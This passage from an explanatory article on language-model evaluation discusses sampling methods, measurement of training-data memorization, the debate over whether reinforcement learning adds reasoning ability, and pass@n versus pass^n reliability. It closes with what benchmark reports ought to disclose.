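Here p is the model's probability for a text, and q(new | old) is the chance that step 2 turns the old version into the new one. The q terms correct for some versions being easier to reach than others. With enough repetitions, texts appear in the right proportions.

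The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the HumanEval programming problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last row is the same model after reinforcement learning on math problems:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened distribution | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
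| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Ordinary sampling thus understated the base model's ability on MATH-500 by 25 points. But a low temperature alone accounted for 19 of those points, without extra computation. The new method generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It also takes longer than a vote over nine samples, because each rewrite starts from the result of the previous one, so the rewrites can't run in parallel.

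The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing for another model, Phi-3.5-mini, because training on math had made it worse at coding. The trained model solved 13.4 percent of HumanEval, compared with 21.3 percent for the base model and 73.2 percent for sharpened sampling.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute much of the computation to choosing positions at random. The sharpened distribution differs from the ordinary one mainly at a few clusters of tokens where the model's uncertainty is high, so most rewrites start where there is little to change. Their version rewrites only near those tokens and skips blocks where uncertainty is low.

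### How much training text a model can reproduce

A single greedy answer also understates how much text a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues' beam search, which finds many near-copies of a passage in one run, measures memorization more completely. The problem of selecting the right answer doesn't arise, because the researchers already have the passage they are looking for.

Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could produce the next 50. In the looser version of the test, up to five tokens could differ. They counted a passage as reproducible if the acceptable versions together had a probability of at least 0.001. The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B, an open model trained on them, could reproduce:

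| Method | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, b = 20 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The beam search found about four times as many passages as the usual test, which uses greedy decoding and counts only exact copies, but it used about 20 times as much computation. More of the increase came from allowing small edits than from looking beyond the greedy answer. The rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained, so the method wasn't just finding text that is easy to predict.

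With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the looser test found 1,606 more passages. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had zero probability because it contained a token outside the 40 most probable, and the researchers sampled only from those 40. The differences were typically as small as a space next to a dash. All these results are lower bounds, since the beam can drop some of the copies.

A threshold of one in a thousand would be a poor standard for a math tutor, but it makes sense for privacy or copyright risks, because a popular model answers far more than a thousand requests and one leak can cause harm.

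### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute about whether this training teaches the model to solve new problems.

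On math, code and questions about images, models given further training did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its further-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

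The trained models' answers were also highly probable under the base model, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely to be sampled but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, improved results at every number of attempts.

Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, because passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

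According to Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, some critics blamed the measure and others thought the training had been too short. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion, that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Yang tested whether the crossover, where the base model overtakes the trained one, was real.

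One problem was the token limit. An answer that reaches the limit before giving a result counts as wrong, and base models hit it more often because they ramble. On the same 1,000 problems, the limit alone decided what a comparison of DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model appeared to show:

| Token limit | Base answers cut short | Trained answers cut short | Base model overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | no |
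| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | apparently, but within statistical error |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | yes |

Yang tested nine public models at the usual token limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one model passed a statistical test for a crossover, and it passed narrowly. None passed after a correction for multiple tests. On 1,060 new problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, starting between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss.

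The crossover, where it was real, came from a small minority of problems. On average, training improved the chance of solving hard problems. But on 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of these problems even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

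A few such failures matter much more over hundreds of attempts than on a single one. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.01 percent, that chance falls to 2.5 percent. In Yang's own training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the models trained with all four versions of reinforcement learning trailed the base model from about 200 attempts up to 4,096.

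*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. It treats training as changing how often the model uses each of several strategies, which it applies to many problems. Once the strategies specialize, any update that raises average accuracy must lower success on some problem. This fits Yang's results, but the proof assumes that training works this way, and the two 7-billion-parameter models show that the loss can be too small to detect.

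Both sides can therefore be partly right. Reinforcement learning often makes existing solutions more likely and sometimes makes a few of them very rare. Whether it also adds ability depends on how often a model must solve a problem to count as able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success. If training raises the rate to one in two, pass@n with a large enough n counts the problem as solvable both before and after training, but only the trained model is useful to someone who wants an answer. The experiments cover fairly small open models, so they don't settle what much longer training does to the largest ones.

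### How much credit the selector deserves

A high pass@n can reflect the checker's ability more than the model's. A program that listed every possible text in order would eventually produce a correct proof of any provable theorem, and a proof checker would identify it, but that wouldn't make the listing program good at mathematics.

The model still matters at realistic numbers of attempts. With the same tests and 10,000 attempts, Gemma 2B solved 7.1 percent of the programming problems, while every Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters, solved none. Comparing models with the same selector shows how much the model contributes. The selector also matters, since PaLM 2's ten branches solved 37 or 72 percent of problems depending on how Wang and Zhou chose among them.

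That confidence score came from the model itself, so in that case the model could partly identify its own good answers. But when Hashimoto and colleagues ranked chat models' HumanEval answers by probability, the models tended to assign higher probability to the programs that failed, whether the decoding method was greedy decoding, beam search or contrastive search. If an expert has to pick the right answer instead, the result measures the expert's ability as well as the model's.

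### When one success overstates reliability

Current models can contribute to research mathematics and still fail questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the wording, names or layout vary but the task stays the same.

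Each model answered every question six times. Besides pass@n, Kelly and colleagues calculated pass^n, the chance that all n attempts are correct. With c correct answers out of N, it is:

pass^n = C(c, n) / C(N, n)

If a model gets a question right in five of its six attempts, its average accuracy is 83 percent. Its pass@4 is 100 percent, because any four of the attempts include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 33 percent, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts are all correct. For a family of four questions, the researchers multiply the four pass^4 values to estimate the chance that the model gets all 16 answers right.

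The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. With 16 attempts spread over a family, they always got at least one right. But they got all 16 right in only 86 percent of families on average, with individual models ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. For the weakest of the 18 models, the chance of getting at least one right was 80 percentage points higher than the chance of getting all 16 right.

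These failures were concentrated in certain questions. If a model had an independent 97 percent chance on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only 61 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 86 percent. A user who avoids those questions can therefore rely on the model more than the average suggests. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text.

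The test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development. The human testers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, even though the final set includes only questions that at least three out of four of them had solved. The models also had no tools, so a system that can run code or zoom in on an image might do better.

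### What a reported score should state

Llama 3 8B solves either 98 percent or 41 percent of MATH problems with 10,000 attempts at each, depending on the rule that turns those attempts into a result. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives the number of attempts and the rule. If the rule used the answer key or hidden tests, a user who has neither can't expect the same accuracy.

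The report should also include the prompt, the decoding settings, the available tools, the token limit and the share of answers that reached that limit. Prompting PaLM 2 for reasoning more than doubled its score on GSM8K, and lowering the temperature raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19 points. The token limit alone could reverse the comparison in Yang's study.

To judge whether the extra attempts were worthwhile, readers need to know the total computation, including discarded answers and any scoring. Karan and Du give a figure of 8.84 times the tokens, which lets readers ask whether a larger model would have done better with the same amount of computation.

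The number of problems limits how precise a score can be. With 128 problems, a score of 41 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, however many answers the model gives to each. Yang likewise found that adding problems reduces the uncertainty of a comparison far more than adding attempts per problem.

The most useful figure to report depends on who will use it. For a program that runs unattended, pass^n is more relevant than average accuracy. The required success rate can also change the result greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra's time horizon. For a dangerous task, a low success rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. At 1 percent per attempt, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, but a safety test that allows one attempt would probably record that the model failed at the task.
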